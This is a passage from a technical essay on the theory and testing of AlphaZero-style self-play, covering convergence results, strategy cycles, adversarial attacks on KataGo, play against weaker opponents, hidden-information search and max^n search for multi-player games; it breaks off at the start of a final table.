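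The noise in AlphaGo Zero's priors and its random choice of the first 30 moves reduce this risk, but they cannot cover every position. A related problem is that the network can get too little training on important positions deeper in the game if every game starts from the initial position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites work by Trudeau and Bowling on this problem.

A neural network also uses the same weights for every position. A change that corrects the value of one position can make the value of another less accurate, so later rounds may undo earlier progress. The fixed-point argument therefore shows what kind of policy the loop should stop at, but it does not prove that a deep network will reach it. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026, with a preface from 2020) describes a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning as future work.

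### Theory that narrows the gap

Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, came close to a convergence proof for an AlphaGo Zero-style loop. They showed that it converges to the equilibrium value if it meets three conditions:

- **Improvement.** In any state, the search reduces the expected error of the current estimates by a fixed proportion.
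- **Generalisation.** Training on a suitable finite set of states gives estimates for all states whose errors are at most a constant times those in the training data.
- **Exploration.** The program visits such a set of states within a finite expected number of steps.

If these conditions hold, and the search reduces the error by more than generalisation increases it, the total error shrinks by a constant factor in every round. For example, Shah and colleagues consider a nearest-neighbour method, which estimates a state's value from similar states in the training data and can multiply the error by up to four. To halve the error in each round, the search then has to cut it to an eighth of its previous size.

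Shah and colleagues prove that all three conditions hold for a combination of MCTS, nearest neighbours and random exploration, in games with deterministic moves and discounted rewards. What this implies for AlphaZero is limited because the number of steps needed for an error of ε grows roughly as ε^−(d+4), where d is the number of dimensions of the state space. With ten dimensions, halving the error would take about 16,000 times as many steps, and a Go board has 361 points. The result is also limited because the generalisation condition applies to the worst error in any state. Shah and colleagues say that a complete proof that deep networks generalise "seems beyond the reach of existing techniques".

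Other work looks at the improvement step. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately solve an optimisation problem. The solution is the probability distribution y over moves that maximises

Σ_a q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

Here q(a) is the search's value for move a, and KL(p, y) measures how far y is from the network's prior p. The weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so a longer search relies more on its values and less on the prior. For the opponent's two replies to L after 100 visits, this formula gives L2 a probability of 95.8%, close to its 96 visits in the earlier calculation.

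The exact solution is therefore at least as good as the prior, judged by the search's own values. Setting y = p has no penalty, so a different y can be the solution only if it raises the average q. But the visit counts only approximate this solution. If the solution stays fixed during the search, Grill and colleagues' bound limits the error for each move to about 0.04 in a position with 35 moves and 800 simulations. With 250 moves, as in Go, the bound is 0.24, which is too loose to guarantee much. Their analysis also concerns a single decision-maker. It can describe the choice at each turn in a game, but it does not show that the values q are right or that self-play converges.

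The approximation can even make the policy worse. Suppose four moves have priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last has a value of 1 while the others have a value of 0. The prior policy has an expected value of 0.1. A search with two simulations tries only the first two moves, so the new policy, which is based on visit counts, never plays the last move and has an expected value of 0.

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. Their search samples a set of different moves by adding random noise to the logarithms of the priors. It then divides the simulations among these moves and repeatedly drops the weaker half. The resulting policy provably improves on the prior, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls unusual among variants of MCTS. The method matched the state of the art in Go, chess and Atari, and did significantly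 better than earlier methods when given few simulations. However, *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among its assumptions, so a missing minus sign in the backups would invalidate the guarantee.

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a whole training algorithm, KLENT, converges in zero-sum games of finite length. Much like the fixed-point argument, the proof works backward from final positions. In a test game with seven states, the values near the end were the first to become accurate. But KLENT converges to a slightly random policy, in which a move's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the move's value. With α = 0.1, a move worth 0.2 less than the only alternative would still be played 12% of the time.

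### How training against the latest version can cycle

The fixed-point argument also relies on players moving one at a time. In rock-paper-scissors they choose simultaneously, and the only equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. Suppose the first version of a program always plays rock and each new version is a best response to the one before it. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. Each new version beats the previous one in every game, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, but the program never gets harder to exploit.

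Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, breaks this cycle by responding to the average of all earlier play. The table shows what happens if the first version plays rock, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. When two responses are equally good, the new version picks the one that beats the latest version.

| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of latest version | Exploitability of average |
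|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 34 | 32 | 33 | 1 | 0.01 |

The average approaches the equilibrium, but each version still plays a single option and loses every game to the right reply. To benefit from fictitious play, the program has to pick one of its versions at random for each game.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes fictitious self-play, a version of fictitious play for neural networks that trains each new policy against randomly chosen earlier ones. AlphaGo's pool works similarly. However, AlphaGo makes small updates to one network instead of computing a full best response each time, and it keeps the final network instead of the average, so the guarantee for fictitious play does not directly apply.

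If both players in a two-player zero-sum game use algorithms from a broader class, called no-regret algorithms, their average strategies also converge to a Nash equilibrium, as *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) explains. In the long run, a no-regret algorithm does at least as well on average as the best single action would have done in hindsight.

If the latest policy converged to an equilibrium, a program could discard the old ones. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) proves that it does converge when both players use an algorithm called ARTD. To get twice as close to an equilibrium, ARTD needs about 16 times as many rounds, compared with more than 500 times as many under the previous bound.

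Another option is to solve the game among the versions found so far. In the double oracle method, each new version is a best response to the equilibrium of that smaller game. In Zhang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example, the method starts with rock, adds paper and then scissors, and then finds the equilibrium of the full game. A generalisation called PSRO (policy-space response oracles) uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses in larger games. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) notes that PSRO reaches an equilibrium in finitely many iterations if the best responses are exact, but that the number of iterations is hard to predict.

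### Cycles in Go and other real games

Go has an optimal policy that never randomises, but imperfect policies can form a cycle in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, by Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, proves that Go contains such a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies.

In the proof, each player uses its early moves, while either side can still win, to send a message that identifies its strategy. The two strategies can then win or lose on purpose according to a table agreed in advance, which can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. Even in noughts and crosses, the moves can identify 47 strategies. In Go, a player can send at least 1,000 bits, enough to identify 2^1000 strategies.

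Nobody would play these strategies to win, so we can learn little from the proof about cycles among good players. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that real games have many cycles among mediocre strategies but few among the strongest and the weakest. Plotted with strength as the height and the amount of cycling as the width, such a game is shaped like a spinning top. To test this, they sampled about 1,000 search-based players per game, including some that tried to lose, and recorded the results of every pairing. The real games they examined had the predicted shape, although their version of Go used a 3×3 board.

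They then simulated training with populations of different sizes. Each step replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all the real games, but above a critical size, training converged to the best strategies in almost every case. The critical size may be smaller for a real training method, because choosing the weakest suitable player deliberately slows progress.

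This could explain why AlphaZero manages without a pool. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search makes a program strong enough to start near the narrow part of the spinning top, where playing against itself is enough. But they infer this partly from which training methods worked, and they did not measure cycles among AlphaZero's own versions.

AlphaGo Zero's training fits this explanation. Silver and colleagues report that its strength rose smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had led them to expect. But they measured strength with Elo ratings, which give each player a single number. A steady rise rules out a program that only cycles through strategies without improving, though versions of similar strength could still beat one another in a cycle.

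## Testing the zero-sum guarantee: exploitable errors, weak opponents and hidden information

An Elo rating summarises a program's results against the opponents it has met. The rating doesn't show whether some other opponent would beat the program, so a tester has to search for one.

A program can also fall short in a zero-sum game without making any errors. Minimax play often wins less than it could against a weak opponent. When a game hides information, ordinary tree search can produce a bad policy even if all its value estimates are right. These problems all arise in zero-sum games, so giving each player a separate payoff would not fix them.

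### Training an adversary to find errors

Exploitability depends on the best response, and finding an exact best response means going through the whole game tree. That is easy for a tiny poker game and impossible for Go. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, train an adversary instead. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces a single-player problem, and reinforcement learning can search for a good solution to it. Their procedure has four steps:

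1. Freeze the program under test.
2. Train a new network to beat it, using AlphaZero's combination of search and learning.
3. In the adversary's search, take the program's moves from the program's own policy.
4. Compare the trained adversary's average payoff with the value of the game.

Step 3 is the main change. AlphaZero's search assumes the strongest reply, but the adversary's search must be based on the replies the program will actually play, including the bad ones.

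The result is a lower bound on exploitability, because no adversary can do better than a true best response. In small games, Timbers and colleagues could check the bound against the exact answer. Their neural-network adversary found 94% of what a best response could win from a random player in Liar's Dice, and 86% in Leduc poker, a small test game. The exact calculation for Leduc poker takes 30 microseconds, compared with 150 seconds for the adversary, so training an adversary only makes sense when a game is too large for the exact method.

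A failed attack is weak evidence that a program has no exploitable errors. In chess, the adversary learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but not versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Those versions may still have had weaknesses that a better adversary would find.

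In Go, the adversary learned to beat the program at every search budget tested, although the exploit depended on how computers score the game. Human players remove "dead" stones, which cannot avoid capture, before counting the score, but most computer rules leave them on the board. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, and the computer rules gave the adversary the win. The program's network gave passing a very low prior, so the search missed this ending until it was too late, and the network then valued the losing position as a certain win.

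### Beating KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used a similar method on a much stronger target, KataGo. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and it learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, which stayed fixed during the attack.

The adversary started from random play, so a full-strength KataGo would have won every game. Training therefore began against an early version of KataGo without search and moved to a stronger opponent whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

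The adversary's search assumed that KataGo picks moves straight from its network without searching. This is wrong whenever KataGo does search, but it takes little compute. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's simulated turns, which multiplies the compute by KataGo's search budget. The final adversary did so well with the simpler version that the more accurate one brought no improvement in the tests where Wang and colleagues had enough compute to run it.

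The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

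Repeating the attack on the repaired program produced an adversary with a different strategy, one that does not depend on scoring rules. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo using 4,096 visits (roughly, simulations) per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. If the adversary plays each colour equally often, the value of the game averages 0, so this win rate implies that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.95, out of a possible 1.

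More search helps KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Each figure comes from 50 games, so the 95% confidence interval for the 72% win rate runs from about 58% to 84%.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. This cycle does not directly contradict the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, because two of the three players, the adversary and the amateurs, are weak. But it shows that a program near the top can still lose to a strange strategy used by a much weaker player, and a program that only plays itself may never meet such a strategy.

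Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

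### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued the adversary's training against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

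In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, iterated adversarial training, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the result. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings.

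The table gives the win rate of cyclic adversaries against each program. The top three rows use the same adversary. In the other rows, the attackers trained it further against repaired or redesigned programs.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with cyclic positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
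| The same, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

New attacks beat every defence, even though each defence worked against the old ones. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits. Another adversary used a trick that involves no ring and gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it also did worse against longer searches.

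The new cyclic attacks differ from the old ones mainly in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. People find all the variants about equally easy to handle. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular examples rather than the general idea.

The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to correct them. They reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it. They also allow that deep learning in general may be the cause. A direct test would be to train a Go program with a population method such as PSRO and then attack it in the same way.

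Some newer work looks for positions that a program plays badly, rather than training an opponent to exploit it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a diverse set of such positions and needs no training. This is faster than training an adversary, but a bad position adds to a program's exploitability only if an opponent can steer the game there.

For someone testing a program, the KataGo work suggests a few rules.

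- Report the adversary's win rate together with both players' search budgets and the cost of training the adversary. A win rate at 512 visits says little about 65,536.
- After each repair, train a new adversary. Old ones only show that the program has learned to handle old attacks.
- Check that the adversary loses to a player whom the program beats. Otherwise it may simply be a stronger player, and Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call its wins an attack.
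- Look at the games. An exploit of the scoring rules matters if the program will play under those rules, but it says little about how well the program understands the game.

### Strong play and perfect play

An adversary finds one weakness at a time. In games that mathematicians have solved, a tester can compare every move with the correct one.

Zhou and Riis (2022) did this with Nim in *Impartial Games*. Two players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winner can be found by writing the heap sizes in binary and adding them without carrying. If the result, called the nim-sum, is zero, the player to move loses against correct play. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary, so their nim-sum is 010. The player to move can win by reducing the heap of 3 to 1, because 001, 100 and 101 add up to 000.

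Nim is a zero-sum game with perfect information, so it meets all the assumptions of AlphaZero's search. But an AlphaZero-style program learned it well only on small boards. As the number of heaps grew, its network became no better than guessing at suggesting moves or judging who was winning. Zhou and Riis put the limit at fewer than ten heaps, though they would have expected the method to handle 50 or more.

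"Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning" attributes the network's difficulty with Nim to parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. In Go or chess, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a fair guess about who is ahead. In Nim, hiding a single heap can make the rest of the board useless for judging who is ahead, because changing that heap can reverse the result. The network therefore can't improve gradually by learning rough patterns. Its bad estimates lead to bad moves in self-play, and the results of those games give it wrong labels to train on.

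Their network was small, with 128 units in its shared layer, so the limit of ten heaps may not hold for every program. But adding layers tended to destabilise training, and adjusting the settings did not help much.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in every legal position. For example, on a Nim board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the winning opening move is to take both counters from the larger heap, which leaves an even number of equal heaps. A program can memorise that move. But if the players leave the larger heap alone for a while, the right move depends on whether the number of remaining heaps of one is odd or even, which the program may never have learned to tell.

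The minimax guarantee requires only one winning strategy. A program can ignore positions that this strategy never reaches, but it must have a correct reply to every move the opponent can make along the way. An adversary looks for moves that the program answers incorrectly.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* shows how much the two levels can differ in practice. Kong, Ram and Yu trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players take bites out of a rectangular bar and the player forced to take the poisoned corner loses. They checked the programs' moves with exact solvers, both in full games and in positions reached by random moves. For one version, AZAL, they added the solver's best moves to the training targets.

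| Game and program | Games without a mistake | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 59% |
| Connect Four, AZAL | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 77% |
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50% |
| Chomp 9×10, AZAL | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40% |
| Chomp 10×11, AZAL | 60 of 60 | 100% | 83% |

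On the 10×11 Chomp board, AZAL played 60 games without a mistake but made mistakes in about one in six random positions. Testing it only on full games would have missed those mistakes. The samples contain only 34 to 56 random positions per game, so small differences between them mean little.

The Connect Four figures also count some moves as mistakes even though they don't change the result. The solver scores faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move that wins in ten turns counts as a mistake if another wins in eight. A test of the minimax guarantee should count only the moves that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The standard program made mistakes that changed the result too, since the solver's score in its games moved repeatedly between winning, drawn and lost.

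### Weak opponents

A program that makes no errors can still win far less than it could against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although paper would win every time. Timbers and colleagues measured the same effect in Leduc poker, where a near-equilibrium player won 0.72 per game from a badly trained agent, only 30% of what a best response would have won. In Liar's Dice the share was 87%, so the shortfall varies widely between games.

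This is not a failure of the zero-sum guarantee, which promises only V.

Chess at odds, where the strong player starts without one of its pieces, is a harder case. A player without a queen loses against perfect replies, so every move has a minimax value of −1. Suppose that after move A the opponent has only one winning reply, which a club player finds half the time, and that after move B every reply wins. If any other reply to A loses, A is worth 0 on average against the club player and B is worth −1, but minimax ranks them equally. A real network would give slightly different estimates, such as −0.98 and −0.99, but its errors can easily be larger than that difference.

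Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, has versions that play without a knight, a rook or a queen. They use networks trained for these odds games and a setting called contempt. The user sets how much stronger the engine should assume it is than its opponent, and the engine adjusts its estimated chances of a win, draw or loss to match. Playing without a knight, these versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games.

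Search-contempt, a related method that Ameya Joshi described in 2025, changes the search. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, it stops improving the opponent's choice and draws replies at random, in proportion to the visits each had received by then. In the earlier example with moves L and R, the opponent's bad reply L1 had one of the first ten visits. If the search froze the proportions there, L would stay at −0.46 on average instead of approaching −0.6 as the search continued. The simulated opponent would keep making occasional mistakes, so the program could aim for positions where such mistakes are likely.

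These engines still play to win but change the assumption about the opponent. *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) instead changes the goal to giving a weaker player a close game, without knowing anything about that player. Its search still assumes that the opponent will make the strongest reply.

They tried two versions. Minibal_n picks the move whose value is closest to zero, while Minibal_+ picks the move with the smallest value that isn't negative, and accepts a negative value only if every move has one. If three moves have values of +0.9, +0.2 and −0.1, ordinary minimax plays the one worth +0.9, Minibal_+ the one worth +0.2, and Minibal_n the one worth −0.1.

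Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested both on seven board games, including chess and international draughts. In each game, 20 strong evaluation networks played 20 weak ones. With 20 seconds per move, the players with the strong networks got these results:

| Search | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimax | 94.8% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Minibal_+ | 21.5% | 54.1% | 24.4% |
| Minibal_n | 1.2% | 30.1% | 69.5% |

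Minibal_+ came close to an even score, though mostly through draws. Minibal_n lost far too often, perhaps because it keeps choosing slightly bad positions, which gives the weak player many chances to win. Against much weaker opponents, even Minibal_+ won too often. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave have not yet tested either version on people, so it is unclear whether human players would enjoy the games more.

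Minibal also shows how easily a program can stop being zero-sum. The players' scores still sum to zero, but the goal of a program designed to win narrowly is no longer the opposite of its opponent's. Changing the sign of a single value would therefore give the wrong result, so the algorithm needs separate rules for choosing its own moves and its opponent's.

To test a program against weak opponents, a tester should choose a few fixed ones, train a best response to each, and report the program's winnings as a share of the best response's. For a balanced program, the useful measures are its average result and final margin against players of different strengths. Neither test measures exploitability, which requires a separate adversary. A program that relies on its opponent's mistakes will usually be easier to exploit, because it sometimes passes over the safest move.

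### When the value depends on beliefs

Two-player zero-sum games with hidden information still have a minimax value, but a search can no longer find good play in them by giving each position a fixed number.

Suppose the row player in matching pennies moves first but covers the coin. The column player then shows a coin, and the row player wins if the two match. In equilibrium, the row player's position is worth 0 whether the covered coin is heads or tails. A search that stopped after the row player's move and used these values would rate heads and tails equally, so it might recommend heads every time. The values are correct, but an opponent who noticed the pattern would win every game.

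The position's value really depends on how likely the column player thinks heads is. If the row player chooses heads with probability p and the column player knows this, the row player's value is

−|2p − 1|

This is −1 if p is 1, −0.2 if p is 0.6, and 0 only if p is 0.5. A search that used this function would select a randomised strategy.

Search can also misvalue a game if it guesses the hidden information, solves the game as if everything were visible, and averages over many guesses. In matching pennies, each guess reveals the covered coin to the column player, who can then always win. The search would value the game at +1 for the column player, when its true value is 0. Simultaneous moves cause the same problem.

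Schrittwieser and colleagues left such games aside, but three later systems found ways to search in them.

ReBeL, which Noam Brown, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues published in 2020, assigns values to beliefs instead of positions. A public belief state records how likely each player's possible hidden cards are, given the moves that everyone has seen and the policies that produced them. In the coin example, it is p. ReBeL uses self-play to train a network that estimates the value of these states.

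To choose a move, ReBeL searches a limited part of the game tree and repeatedly adjusts both players' policies in it, using counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a no-regret algorithm for games with hidden information. Each adjustment changes the beliefs at the edge of the searched part, so ReBeL has to use its network to estimate new values there. Brown and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games this process converges to an equilibrium if the network's estimates are accurate. ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 7,500 hands, winning an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

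Student of Games, which Martin Schmid and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, handles games with and without hidden information. It alternates between improving the policies in its current search tree with CFR and adding promising new positions to the tree, much as AlphaZero does. The same algorithm played chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose location is usually secret. It beat the strongest openly available poker program and the best Scotland Yard program. However, this more general algorithm was much weaker than AlphaZero at Go.

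Both methods have to keep track of every possible hidden hand. That is practical in Texas hold'em, where a player has 1,326 possible pairs of cards, but not in Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of about 10³³ possible set-ups. Tseng and colleagues note that Stratego's game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's.

Ataraxos, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues presented in 2025, avoids listing every possible arrangement of the opponent's hidden pieces. It learns a policy through self-play and also trains a network to generate plausible arrangements. On its turn, it samples some of these, tries out continuations and shifts its policy towards the moves that did well. The shift is limited because switching fully to the best-looking move could make its play predictable. After training that cost a few thousand dollars, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful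 Stratego players ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. But 20 games against one person, however strong, cannot show how exploitable the program is.

Testing such a program takes more care than testing a Go program, because the adversary must not see hidden information. If it did, its winnings would be too high to count as a bound on exploitability. The adversary in the work of Timbers and colleagues avoids this by sampling the hidden cards from the exact probabilities that the program's policy implies. This works only if the list of possibilities is short enough to store, which rules out full Stratego. The best place to start is then a smaller version of the game, for which a tester can calculate exploitability exactly.

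It also helps to test each seat separately. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bidding game with hidden digits. Separate adversaries for each place in the bidding order won about 1 point per round from a version with 10,000 training steps, and less from later versions. This suggests that Solly became harder to exploit, although the adversaries did not use search and may have missed remaining weaknesses. An adversary's winnings against several copies of a program at once are harder to interpret, because with three or more players there is no minimax guarantee to compare them with.

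## Searching a game tree when each player has its own payoff

When the players' payoffs don't sum to zero, negating one player's value to get the other's can make the search choose the wrong move, even if it covers the whole game and every value is exact. For example, consider a game with three endings. Player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue, which lets player B choose between the other two endings.

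| A's move | B's reply | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 1 | 1 |
| Continue | First | 3 | 3 |
| Continue | Second | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a search stores only A's payoff and changes its sign at B's turn, as negamax does. It then values B's two replies at −3 and 0 for B, so it predicts the second reply and values continuing at 0 for A. A therefore stops and gets 1. A search that stores B's own payoff compares 3 with 1 and predicts the first reply, so A continues and gets 3.

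Self-play would not reveal the mistake. The same search plays B in the training games, so whenever A continues, B gives up 2 points to leave A with nothing. The results match the prediction, so the network learns that continuing is bad.

The outcome is still a Nash equilibrium. If B plans the second reply, A does best by stopping, and if A stops, B loses nothing by having a bad plan because the game never reaches the position where B would use it. Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the policies are best responses to each other from every position, including those the game never reaches. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium here is for A to continue and B to choose the first reply.

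Taking the difference between the two payoffs doesn't fix the search. The differences (A's payoff minus B's) are 0 for stopping, 0 for the first reply and −1 for the second, so the search still predicts the second reply and stops. Alpha-beta pruning fails too, because once the search has found that stopping gives A 1 and that one of B's replies gives A 0, it skips B's other replies and may never reach the ending that both players like best.

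### One payoff for each player

The repair is to store a list of payoffs, one per player, and to let each player maximise its own entry. Luckhardt and Irani (1986), in *An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games*, called this search max^n. It has two rules:

1. At the end of the game, or where the search stops, the value is the list of every player's payoff or estimated payoff.
2. At player i's turn, the value is the whole list from the move whose i-th entry is highest.

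In one of their examples, players A, B and C each choose left or right in turn. The table shows C's options after each pair of moves by A and B, with payoffs in the order A, B, C.

| A | B | C's options | C's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | (3, 3, 3) or (2, 2, 5) | (2, 2, 5) |
| Left | Right | (2, 5, 2) or (0, 4, 4) | (0, 4, 4) |
| Right | Left | (5, 2, 2) or (4, 0, 4) | (4, 0, 4) |
| Right | Right | (4, 4, 0) or (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

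B goes right either way, getting 4 instead of 2 if A went left and 1 instead of 0 if A went right. A therefore gets 0 by going left and 1 by going right, so A goes right and everyone gets 1. All three would prefer (3, 3, 3), but C would choose (2, 2, 5) over it. The equilibrium that max^n finds can be bad for every player.

Luckhardt and Irani proved that max^n always produces an equilibrium if it searches the whole tree. Suppose one player changes policy while the others keep theirs. At the last turn where the new policy differs, max^n had already chosen the move with the highest payoff for that player, so the change gains nothing there. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the start. The argument holds from any position, so the equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

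### When a player is indifferent

If B's options are instead (3, 2) and (0, 2), B gets 2 either way, but A gets 3 from the first and 0 from the second. A should continue if B would choose the first, and otherwise stop and take 1. Neither B's payoff nor the rules of the game determine which option B will choose.

Luckhardt and Irani wrote that when a tie occurs it "does not matter which move is selected", because every choice leads to an equilibrium. Every choice does lead to one, but the equilibria have different payoffs. This game has infinitely many equilibria, since B can also choose at random. A should continue whenever B picks the first option more than a third of the time.

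In a two-player zero-sum game this can't happen, because two moves that are worth the same to B are also worth the same to A. Near-ties are harmless too. If every value at the edge of a minimax search is wrong by at most 0.01, the value at the root is also wrong by at most 0.01, since a maximum or minimum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs.

Max^n has no such limit. If B's options are really (3, 2.01) and (0, 2.00), an error of 0.02 in one of B's values can reverse the predicted choice and change A's value from 3 to 0. Sturtevant, Zinkevich and Bowling (2006) warn in *Prob-Maxn* that a mistake at a single position can change the payoff of the resulting strategy by any amount. This is worrying for a program that gets its values from a neural network, because those values contain small errors throughout the tree.

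Exact ties are also common in ordinary board games for three or more players. A player who is certain to lose usually gets the same payoff whoever wins, but may still decide the winner with their next move. Players call someone in this position a kingmaker.

In a 2013 thesis on multi-player search, Nijssen tested three ways to handle kingmakers in Focus, a board game about capturing stacks of pieces. Each was an addition to MCTS that marks a position as decided once the search has proved who will win. The cautious version did this only if every move led to the same winner, and otherwise left the position open. The other two relied on assumptions, one that a kingmaker would never let the searching player win, and the other that a kingmaker would favour whichever possible winner moves next. With four players, the cautious version won 53% of its games against plain MCTS, while the other two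 won 45% and 43%.

### What self-play can converge to

The fixed-point argument for self-play still works with a list of values, but its conclusion is weaker. Let v_i(s) be player i's average payoff if everyone follows the policy μ from state s, and suppose that no player can improve at any turn. If i is the player to move in s, then

v_i(s) = max over a of v_i(f(s, a))

Every move μ plays is therefore a best move for the player making it. Working back from the final positions, as before, shows that μ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

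In the zero-sum case, the same backward steps also showed that the values were unique. When each player has its own payoff, the equation determines only the payoff of the player to move. The other players' payoffs depend on how μ divides its choices among equally good moves, and those payoffs affect decisions earlier in the game. There may therefore be many targets instead of the single target v*. Two training runs that differ only in their random numbers could stop at different equilibria, with neither able to improve.

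Two training runs can break B's tie between (3, 2) and (0, 2) differently. In one run, B learns to choose (3, 2) and A learns to continue. In the other, B learns to choose (0, 2) and A learns to stop. If A from the first run plays B from the second, A continues and gets 0, although it could have had 1 by stopping.

If no player is ever indifferent between two endings, the subgame-perfect equilibrium is unique, and exact rounds of improvement will find it. Even then, the program has no guarantee against opponents who depart from that equilibrium. In the original game, A can guarantee itself 1 by stopping, but if it continues, it gets 0 against a B that cares more about A losing than about its own payoff.

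### Other assumptions about the players

A designer who does not trust max^n has several alternatives. The last column shows what A would do in the game with the tie.

| Search | Assumption about the other players | Pruning | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max^n | Each maximises its own payoff, and a fixed rule breaks ties | Little | Depends on the rule |
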